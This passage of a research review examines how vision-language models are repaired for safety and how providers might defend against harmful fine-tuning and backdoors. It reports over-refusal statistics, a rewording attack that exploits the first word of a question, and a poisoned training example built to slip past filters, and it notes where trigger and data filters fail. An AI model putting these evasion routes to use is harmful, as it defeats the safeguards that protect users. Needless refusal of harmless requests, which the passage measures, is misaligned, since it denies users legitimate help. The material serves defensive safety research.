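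The model had probably not lost that much knowledge. On POPE, where the answer is yes or no, it scored 19.20%, far below chance. Rong and colleagues say that the model stopped giving answers in the required format and overfitted to the safety data. They don't mention adding ordinary examples, so they may have used VLGuard alone, which Zong and colleagues had warned against. VLGuard's answers also contain no step-by-step reasoning, so they poorly suit a model built to reason before answering. The result is good evidence that VLGuard can ruin a newer model, but it doesn't show what would happen with a carefully chosen mixture of safety and ordinary examples.

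### The first word of the question

Chen and colleagues examined VLGuard's wording for the cause of over-refusal. More than 80% of its harmless questions begin with "what". All instructions that begin with "share" are harmful, and their target answers are refusals. A model could therefore do well in training by relying on the first word.

To test this, they reworded the questions about harmful images in VLGuard's test set to begin with "what". They tried three versions of each question and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. They also reworded harmless questions to begin with "share", using one version of each. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods.

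| Training | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

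Some of the rise in attack success comes from having three attempts, which also helped against the original model. With one attempt, the attack still succeeded on 24.66% of the 442 questions (about 109) against the model with VLGuard mixed in, compared with one question before the rewording. Paraphrases that did not begin with "what" had little effect, so the word seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues hid the word from the model, the probability of a refusal rose sharply.

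The effect of "share" on harmless questions is even clearer. The original model's refusal rate didn't change, while both repaired models went from refusing almost none to refusing more than 90%. This may also explain part of what Guo and colleagues saw, since a request to describe a picture doesn't usually begin with "what".

A test can greatly overstate the repair if its questions are in the same style as the training data. Chen and colleagues call the apparent safety of repaired models a "mirage", but that is too strong for VLGuard as a whole. Even with reworded questions and three attempts, the repaired models did better than the original model did on the unchanged questions.

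### Unlearning as an alternative

The unlearning methods avoid the association between words and refusals because they don't use VLGuard's refusals as target answers. RMU changes the model's internal vectors for harmful examples until they resemble a random vector. It minimises

$$\ell_{\text{harm}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is a harmful example, $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's vector for it at a chosen layer, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. NPO instead lowers the probability that the model gives to harmful examples, relative to the original model.

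Both methods often made training unstable or broke the model when used alone, so Chen and colleagues added ordinary training on VLGuard's harmless questions. A similar problem may explain why another group's attempt at text-only unlearning left LLaVA producing repetitive text. With the added training, RMU lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on four visual tests by less than two points each.

The unlearned models' low attack success rates come at least partly from irrelevant replies rather than refusals. On the original harmful questions, the RMU model refused 4.75% of the time and gave an irrelevant reply 93.96% of the time. The NPO model's answers were about half refusals and half irrelevant replies. An irrelevant reply withholds the harmful information but gives an ordinary user no explanation. It can also be unsafe when the user needs a warning, as with the question about warming one's hands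 beside a burning shed.

RMU's advantage was smaller on questions from the other safety dataset. Before rewording, it was slightly less safe than the model with VLGuard mixed in, with a rate of 17.73% against 14.34%. With the rewording, it was safer, at 22.64% against 37.73%.

### Training on reasons and preferences

Another response to over-refusal is to change the target answers. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* used a much larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, to rewrite VLGuard's refusals so that each one first explains why the request is unsafe. It also introduced MIS, a dataset in which every example has two images. For instance, a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom might each be harmless, but a question that connects them could be about secret filming. The training set has 4,000 such examples, with answers that describe the images and work out the danger, plus 500 ordinary examples.

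On MIS's own test questions, the training cut InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate from about 80% to below 1%. The same process generated the training and test examples, so this was the easiest test to pass. SIUO, a separate set of image and text pairs that are harmless individually but dangerous together, is more informative. The share of safe answers on it rose from 24.85% to 71.26%, compared with 64.23% after training on the rewritten version of VLGuard. The average score on five general tests rose slightly, from 60.47 to 61.30.

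The paper describes these gains as coming without any trade-offs in general ability, but the model did become more cautious with harmless requests. MSSBench pairs the same question with two pictures, one that makes it safe to help and one that makes it dangerous. A model that ignored the picture would be equally cautious in both cases. A simple measure of whether it uses the picture is therefore

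$$D = A_{\text{danger}} - (100 - A_{\text{safe}})$$

where $A_{\text{danger}}$ and $A_{\text{safe}}$ are the percentages of correct responses in dangerous and safe scenes. This assumes that mistakes in safe scenes are nearly always unnecessary caution. The table shows the results for InternVL2.5-8B, with $D$ calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Correct in safe scenes | Correct in dangerous scenes | D |
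|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.67 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| VLGuard | 63.33 | 60.33 | 23.66 |
| VLGuard with explanations | 88.33 | 35.44 | 23.77 |
| Two-image data | 87.67 | 40.00 | 27.67 |

The explanations made the model much less cautious in both safe and dangerous scenes, and $D$ barely changed. The two-image data raised $D$ by about four points. Most of the difference between these methods on MSSBench is therefore in how readily the model warns or refuses, rather than in how well it recognises danger. According to the paper, plain VLGuard succeeded in dangerous scenes by refusing most images, but a model that did only that would have a $D$ near zero.

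Preference data gives a model two answers to compare instead of one to copy. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected 93,258 training examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The repaired LLaVA often refused harmless questions from this dataset. Twelve models wrote the answers, and GPT-4V chose between them based on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce bias towards whichever answer came first.

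Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these preferences and reported substantial gains in harmlessness and helpfulness. Including helpfulness in the comparison should discourage needless refusals. However, a safety classifier flagged 11.7% of the preferred answers (roughly 10,900) as unsafe, compared with 42.23% of the rejected ones. An answer only had to be better than its alternative to be preferred. A developer who used the preferred answers for ordinary fine-tuning might therefore add far more harmful examples than Zong and colleagues found in LLaVA's data.

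Rong and colleagues penalise over-refusal more directly. Their method, SafeGRPO, has the model label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe before it answers. The model generates several responses to each request, and training favours those with a higher reward:

$$R = F \times (0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$$

$F$ is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise. $T$ measures whether the labels are correct, and is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. $B$ is 1 only if that label is correct and the model then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. Refusing a safe request therefore loses at least half of the reward.

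With this method, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on MOSSBench stayed almost the same, at 20.0%, and its average on the general tests rose from 77.98 to 78.75. Its average safety grade on three jailbreak tests rose from 89.28 to 99.02 out of 100. Training on VLGuard had already raised that grade to 97.01, so the new method's main benefit was avoiding the damage to the other scores. The method's training data included examples from VLGuard and 300 pictures of written requests similar to FigStep's, so the results on those two tests are less impressive.

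Ordinary fine-tuning can also keep over-refusal fairly low if the data contain enough harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) included the original model's correct answers to such requests in the training data. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 24.7% of MOSSBench's harmless questions, up from 15.3%. The rate was 55.0% when they left out all the safety examples with written answers, including those with harmless requests.

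The main concern was requests to mark a place in an image with a point or box, which a robot or other software might then act on. On one test set, the original model refused 78.0% of harmful requests that called for an answer in words, but only 9.7% of those that called for a location. Training on written refusals alone raised the refusal rate for answers in words to 86.5% but lowered the rate for locations to 1.8%. A model can therefore seem repaired in conversation and still mark where to do something harmful.

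### Checking requests with a text-only model

Guo and colleagues suggest leaving the vision-language model as it is and having a text-only model, Llama 3.1, check each request first. If Llama refuses, so does the system; otherwise, the vision-language model answers. For requests that depend on the picture, another model can write a caption for Llama to read.

The checker misses many harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama failed to refuse 79.6% of VLGuard's harmful instructions paired with harmless images, or 71.7% with captions. When the researchers also told it which kind of harm to look for, the rate with captions fell to 31.0%. A real service would not know the kind of harm in advance, although it could give the checker a list of possible harms. Guo and colleagues say some of the missed requests posed little actual risk, so the true failure rate is probably lower.

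In the paper's comparison, the checker gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness than repairing LLaVA models afterwards with VLGuard. The paper presents the checker as evidence that simple safeguards can match elaborate ones on current tests, not as a better defence. The checker does have one advantage against harmful fine-tuning, because training the vision-language model doesn't change the checker's weights. It would keep working after a customer had damaged the model, provided that the customer couldn't remove it.

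### Does the repair last?

Zong and colleagues tried stronger jailbreaks on their repaired LLaVA. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded much less often than before the repair. Images optimised using the model's own weights still made its answers more toxic, though less so than the original model's under the same attack. Neither attack changed the repaired model's weights.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a repaired vision-language model on harmful data again, whether the repair used VLGuard, unlearning, reasoning data or preferences. Lee and colleagues argue in *Compositional Unalignment* that a good benchmark score does not show that a model's safety is hard to remove. The text-only results give some reason for pessimism, because ten harmful examples undid much of Llama-2's safety alignment, which was a far larger effort than training on VLGuard's 3,000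 pairs.

A direct test would be to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, with and without the repair, on the same harmful image-text pairs and measure the attack success rate as the number of pairs grows. If both versions soon had the same rate, the repair would have offered little protection. Repeating the test with harmless data, such as scanned invoices, would show whether ordinary customers' fine-tuning also undoes the repair.

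No one appears to have tried VLGuard on a deliberately attacked model. The damage it repaired came from ordinary visual training. When Gulati and Raval retrained their attacked Gemma model on examples from a different safety dataset, more than half of its misalignment score remained. VLGuard might not suit that model well either, because it mainly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, while the attacked Gemma gave hostile answers to harmless ones.

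## Can a provider prevent the damage?

A provider can make harmful fine-tuning harder, but nobody appears to have shown that it can reliably prevent the damage in a vision-language model. Researchers have mostly used text-only models to test defences meant to preserve refusals. The defences tested with images mostly look for backdoor triggers, which openly harmful data doesn't need.

Suppose an insurance company uploads 10,000 photographs of damaged buildings, each with a question and an answer, to a fine-tuning service. A hundred of the examples are harmful, so $p = 0.01$. One has a photograph of a burning shed, the question "Where could I warm my hands?" and the answer "Right beside it." The provider can act at four points.

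| Point in the process | What the provider can do | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upload | Harden the model against later training | Text only |
| On the data | Remove suspicious examples | With images, mainly against triggers and planted associations |
| During training | Limit how far the model drifts | Text; with images, against triggers |
| Before release | Correct the weights, then test the model | Text; with images, correction mainly against backdoors |

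### Hardening the model before the upload

Before any customer arrives, the provider can train the model so that harmful data will teach it less. A method called Booster rehearses the attack, as Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, explain. At each step of safety alignment, it computes the update that harmful examples would cause, then trains the model so that this update would achieve little. The quantity it minimises is roughly

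$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)\right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on harmful answers. The bracket measures how much one harmful step of size $\epsilon$ would improve the model's harmful answers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training suppresses that improvement. A related method, Vaccine, pushes the model's internal vectors in the direction that most weakens its refusals, and trains it to refuse anyway.

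In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hardened versions of Gemma2-9B, a text-only model, on 100 to 500 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which a classifier judged the exchange harmful.

| Defence | 100 examples | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| Vaccine | 4.3 | 19.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
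| Booster | 4.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

Booster helped a little with 100 or 200 examples and not at all with 300 or more. It did better when the harmful examples were a minority, as they are in the insurer's data. When a quarter were harmful, it lowered the rate from 28.4% to 19.4%. Both methods need careful tuning. Poor settings can make the defence fail or make training unstable, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

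CTRAP, Yi and colleagues' method, is designed to make the model useless under attack rather than keep it safe. It also simulates a harmful step during alignment, but it trains the model so that such a step would push it towards repeating one fixed word. After enough harmful training, the model answers "error error error". After harmless fine-tuning, its accuracy on three ordinary tasks was about the same as without the defence. But a collapsed model is also a failure for the insurer, and someone who slipped harmful examples into the insurer's data might be able to ruin its model on purpose.

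The tests favour all three defences because the harmful examples in the attack came from the same source as those the provider had used to prepare the model. If a model were hardened on text, harmful image-text pairs would differ much more from the examples used to harden it. Ordinary visual training could also weaken the hardening before any customer fine-tuned the model, since it often weakens refusals. A provider would probably have to harden the finished vision-language model, using harmful pairs as well as harmful text, and there seems to be no published test of this.

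### Screening pairs

After the insurer uploads its data, the provider can look for harmful examples and remove them. OpenAI's scan drops images of people and CAPTCHAs, so it would let through an image of a burning shed with no people in view. The other services that accept images face the same difficulty.

Text filters are not enough even for text, because people have got harmful examples past them by rewording or disguising the content. For image-text pairs, the provider also has to judge each photograph together with its question and answer. An insurer has good reasons to upload hundreds of pictures of fires, so a filter that removed them all would ruin the dataset. "Right beside it" is an ordinary answer to most questions about where something is, so there would be no reason for a text filter to remove it.

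Li and colleagues conclude in their survey of multimodal safety that people designing a defence can no longer assume they know which input has been compromised. A provider could use another vision-language model to judge the whole example, but that model may rely mostly on the text, as the safety classifier in the VLSBench checks may have done. Captioning the image for a text-only checker has a similar weakness, because the caption may leave out the detail that matters.

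### Looking for triggers

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* that a model trained on images with a planted patch concentrates its attention on the patch and neglects the rest of the picture. Their filter, BYE, therefore looks for examples in which the model's attention is concentrated on one small part of the image, without judging the examples' content.

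BYE measures this concentration with entropy. Let $a_t$ be the share of attention that the first token of the model's answer gives to image token $t$, averaged over the attention heads in a layer. With $T$ image tokens, the layer's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log a_t$$

If LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention evenly over all 576 image tokens, $H$ would be $\log 576 \approx 6.36$. The black square that Rong and colleagues used as a trigger is one-sixteenth as wide as the image. In the centre of a square picture, it touches four of LLaVA's patches, and attention split evenly among them would give $H = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. Real values lie between these extremes, but poisoned examples should have lower entropy than clean ones.

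The filter works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run it on every training example and record the entropy in each layer.
3. Fit two bell curves to each layer's values, and keep the layers where the curves are clearly separate. Their means must differ by at least twice $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the curves' widths.
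4. Average each example's entropy over those layers, fit two curves again and discard the examples in the lower group.
5. Fine-tune the model again on the rest.

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on school science questions (ScienceQA), questions about abstract diagrams (IconQA), captioning everyday photographs (Flickr30k) and questions about satellite images (RSVQA). They put the square in 10% of the training images and changed the answers for those images to a fixed phrase. The table shows how often the square made the trained model produce that phrase.

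| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B, no filter | LLaVA-1.5-7B, BYE | InternVL2.5-8B, no filter | InternVL2.5-8B, BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.32 | 0.05 | 97.12 | 8.97 |
| IconQA | 87.85 | 0.00 | 92.13 | 6.87 |
| Flickr30k | 82.80 | 1.40 | 76.60 | 12.40 |
| RSVQA | 99.90 | 0.00 | 99.76 | 7.18 |

Scores on clean images changed by less than three points. The filter also worked on LLaVA when the researchers moved the square, replaced it with a chequerboard or used several squares, but it discarded more clean examples in these cases.

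The share of poisoned examples that a filter removes does not reliably predict how the model will behave. For LLaVA, the filter BYE missed about a fifth of the poisoned Flickr30k examples, yet the attack almost never worked. For InternVL, it missed only 0.2% of the poisoned RSVQA examples, but the attack worked 7.18% of the time.

BYE does much worse when the trigger covers the whole image, because there is then no small patch for the model's attention to concentrate on. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) blended a faint pattern over the pictures in ScienceQA, and BYE found none of the poisoned examples for InternVL2.5. BYE also performed poorly with small patches on newer models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it caught 99.87% of the poisoned examples, but only 14.53% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it would have discarded about 65% of the clean data.

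Their own filter, TCAP, compares how much attention the model gives to the system prompt, the image and the question. A trigger tends to upset this balance in a few attention heads, wherever the trigger is in the image. On Qwen3-VL, with small patches as triggers, TCAP caught 95.66% of the poisoned examples, and 97.22% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It also worked with triggers in the text. But all these tests used a fixed output phrase and a poisoning rate of 10%, so the insurer's case, where 1% of the examples contain varied harmful answers, would be harder.

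### Harmful data without a trigger

BYE would probably miss the shed example. Its entropy score depends on the image, the question and the trained weights, but not on the target answer. If the insurer's dataset contained the shed twice, once with "Right beside it" and once with advice to keep well back, both examples would get the same score, so BYE would keep both or discard both. TCAP has the same limitation because it also uses only the attention behind the first token of the model's own answer.

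The same reasoning applies to Faces, the portrait dataset from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, where each loaded question has both a harmful and a safe answer. BYE could catch such harmful examples only by accident, for instance if the harmful questions concerned smaller details than the harmless ones. ImgTrojan would also be difficult to catch, because its trigger is an ordinary photograph with nothing added. Rong and colleagues tested only visual patches, and no one seems to have run either filter on harmful data without triggers.

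A filter that reads the answers has a better chance. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compare each example with its neighbours before any training takes place. Let $e(y)$ be the vector that a text encoder gives to an example's text, scaled to length 1, and let $N(i)$ be the $k$ examples whose images most resemble image $i$. One of their six measures is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e(y_i) \cdot e(y_j)$$

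A low value means similar pictures come with different text. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the dataset and test whether deleting a phrase makes an example fit in better. TraceGuard starts from examples that rank as suspicious on several measures, then looks for others that share their unusual phrases.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would remove 98 of the 100 harmful examples in the insurer's data and about 535 harmless ones. But it may do much worse at $p = 0.01$. In tests of one attack, it missed the poison at all four poisoning rates below 5%. In tests of another, it removed 91% of the poison, but the attack worked as well as before.

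TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. *GradSentry* (2026), which studies filters for text data, warns that clustering methods may find a suspicious group even when all the data is clean. An honest insurer could lose its rarest photographs this way, since rare examples are least like their neighbours. TraceGuard also detects signs of a coordinated attack rather than harm, so it could miss a hundred unrelated pieces of dangerous advice from a careless customer, which may share no pattern.

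### Limiting drift during training

If harmful examples get through the filter, the provider can restrict what training does with them. Lisa, a method for text models that *Antibody* (2026) uses for comparison, alternates between the customer's data and the provider's safety examples. In each phase it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

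where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current data, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ holds the weights from the previous phase and $\mu$ sets the penalty for moving away from them. The customer's data can then pull the model only a short way before the safety examples pull it back.

The penalty applies to useful changes too. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to sort questions by topic. The model refused 4% of AdvBench's harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 89% with Lisa. But Lisa also reduced its sorting accuracy from 63% to 45%, a loss customers would be unlikely to accept. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by only one point, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

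Zhou and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the customer's data, as VLGuard does. That kept Llama's accuracy at 64% and raised its refusals on AdvBench to 87%, but on CATQA, another set of harmful requests, the model still refused only 15%. Safety examples may protect against some kinds of request but do little against others when the dataset also contains harmful data.

Newer methods are meant to restrict only the changes that matter for safety. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the strength of the restriction during training. When 1–9% of the examples were harmful, a range that includes the insurer's dataset, the method kept attack success rates between 1% and 9% on five text models without hurting performance on the ordinary data. This is the most encouraging result for a dataset like the insurer's, but it involved no photographs.

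*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a geometric approach that shows why images could be a problem. Before training, the method collects the internal vectors $x$ that harmful prompts produce at a layer. It then builds a matrix $\Pi$ that cancels those vectors, so that $\Pi x \approx 0$, and replaces every weight update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,\Pi$. The layer's output for a harmful prompt therefore stays almost the same however long training lasts.

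An image in the prompt shifts the internal vector by some amount $m$. The change in the layer's output is then

$$\Delta W\,\Pi\,(x + m) \approx \Delta W\,\Pi\,m$$

The protection covers the part of the vector that comes from the text, but it leaves the part that comes from the image exposed unless $m$ lies among the protected directions. In LLaVA-1.5, the shift from the image is large enough to undo many refusals by itself. To fix this, a provider could also collect vectors from harmful prompts with images, but $\Pi$ would then block more directions and leave less room for the customer's task.

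*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a restriction on training that discourages backdoors from forming, and tests it on image captioning with Flickr30k. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time, and the best of three established defences lowered the rate only to 71.3%. The paper reports better results from its own method, which acts during training, but this method again targets a backdoor trigger rather than a model's general willingness to comply with harmful requests.

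### Correcting the weights before release

The provider can also let training run normally and repair the result. Safe LoRA, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes, starts from two versions of a model, one with safety alignment and one without. The difference between their weights at a layer, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, indicates what alignment changed there. Let $C$ be a projection onto the directions in $V$. The method then replaces the customer's LoRA update according to the rule

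$$\Delta W' = \begin{cases} C\,\Delta W & \text{if } \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W) < \tau \\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the update points mostly along the alignment directions, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it discards the part that points elsewhere. The threshold $\tau$ determines how many layers the method corrects. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which compares several repairs of text models, had to tune $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1.0.

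An update that exactly reversed alignment, $\Delta W = -V$, would lie entirely within the directions the rule keeps, so an exact projection would leave it unchanged. The method therefore seems better suited to accidental drift than to an update that directly opposes alignment.

Applying Safe LoRA to a vision-language model requires an unaligned version, and it is unclear where to get one. Developers often publish text models both with and without alignment, but a $V$ computed from these would describe the language model before visual training and would not cover the projector or the vision encoder. If the insurer's data had changed the encoder, Safe LoRA would have no reference for correcting it.

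Zhou and colleagues made a substitute for the missing model by fine-tuning an aligned model on 500 harmful examples. The difference between the two versions showed which changes remove safety. Their method, LSSF, keeps only the main directions of that difference and adds them back to the customer's model. With LSSF, Llama fine-tuned for topic sorting refused every AdvBench request and kept an accuracy of 64% on its task. Adding back the whole difference, as an earlier method does, cut accuracy to 25%.

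A provider could do the same with harmful image-text pairs, which would also show how harmful training changes the projector and encoder. Zhou and colleagues name multimodal models as future work, since nothing in LSSF depends on a particular architecture. However, their calibration prompts are all text, and the directions that protect refusals of text may differ from those that protect refusals of images. With images, researchers have tested weight corrections mainly against backdoors, not lost refusals.

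The provider can also test the finished model and refuse to release it if it fails, as OpenAI does. The provider does not need to know which examples did the damage, so a test could catch a general loss of refusals caused by the insurer's data even if every filter had missed the cause. The test would have to include requests with images, and it would still miss a backdoor whose trigger the provider did not know.

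The test also protects only people who use the provider's copy of the model. A customer whose version of Qwen3-VL fails can download the original weights and train them elsewhere, without the filter, the restrictions or the test. Only a defence built into those weights would remain, and researchers have so far tested that kind only on text.
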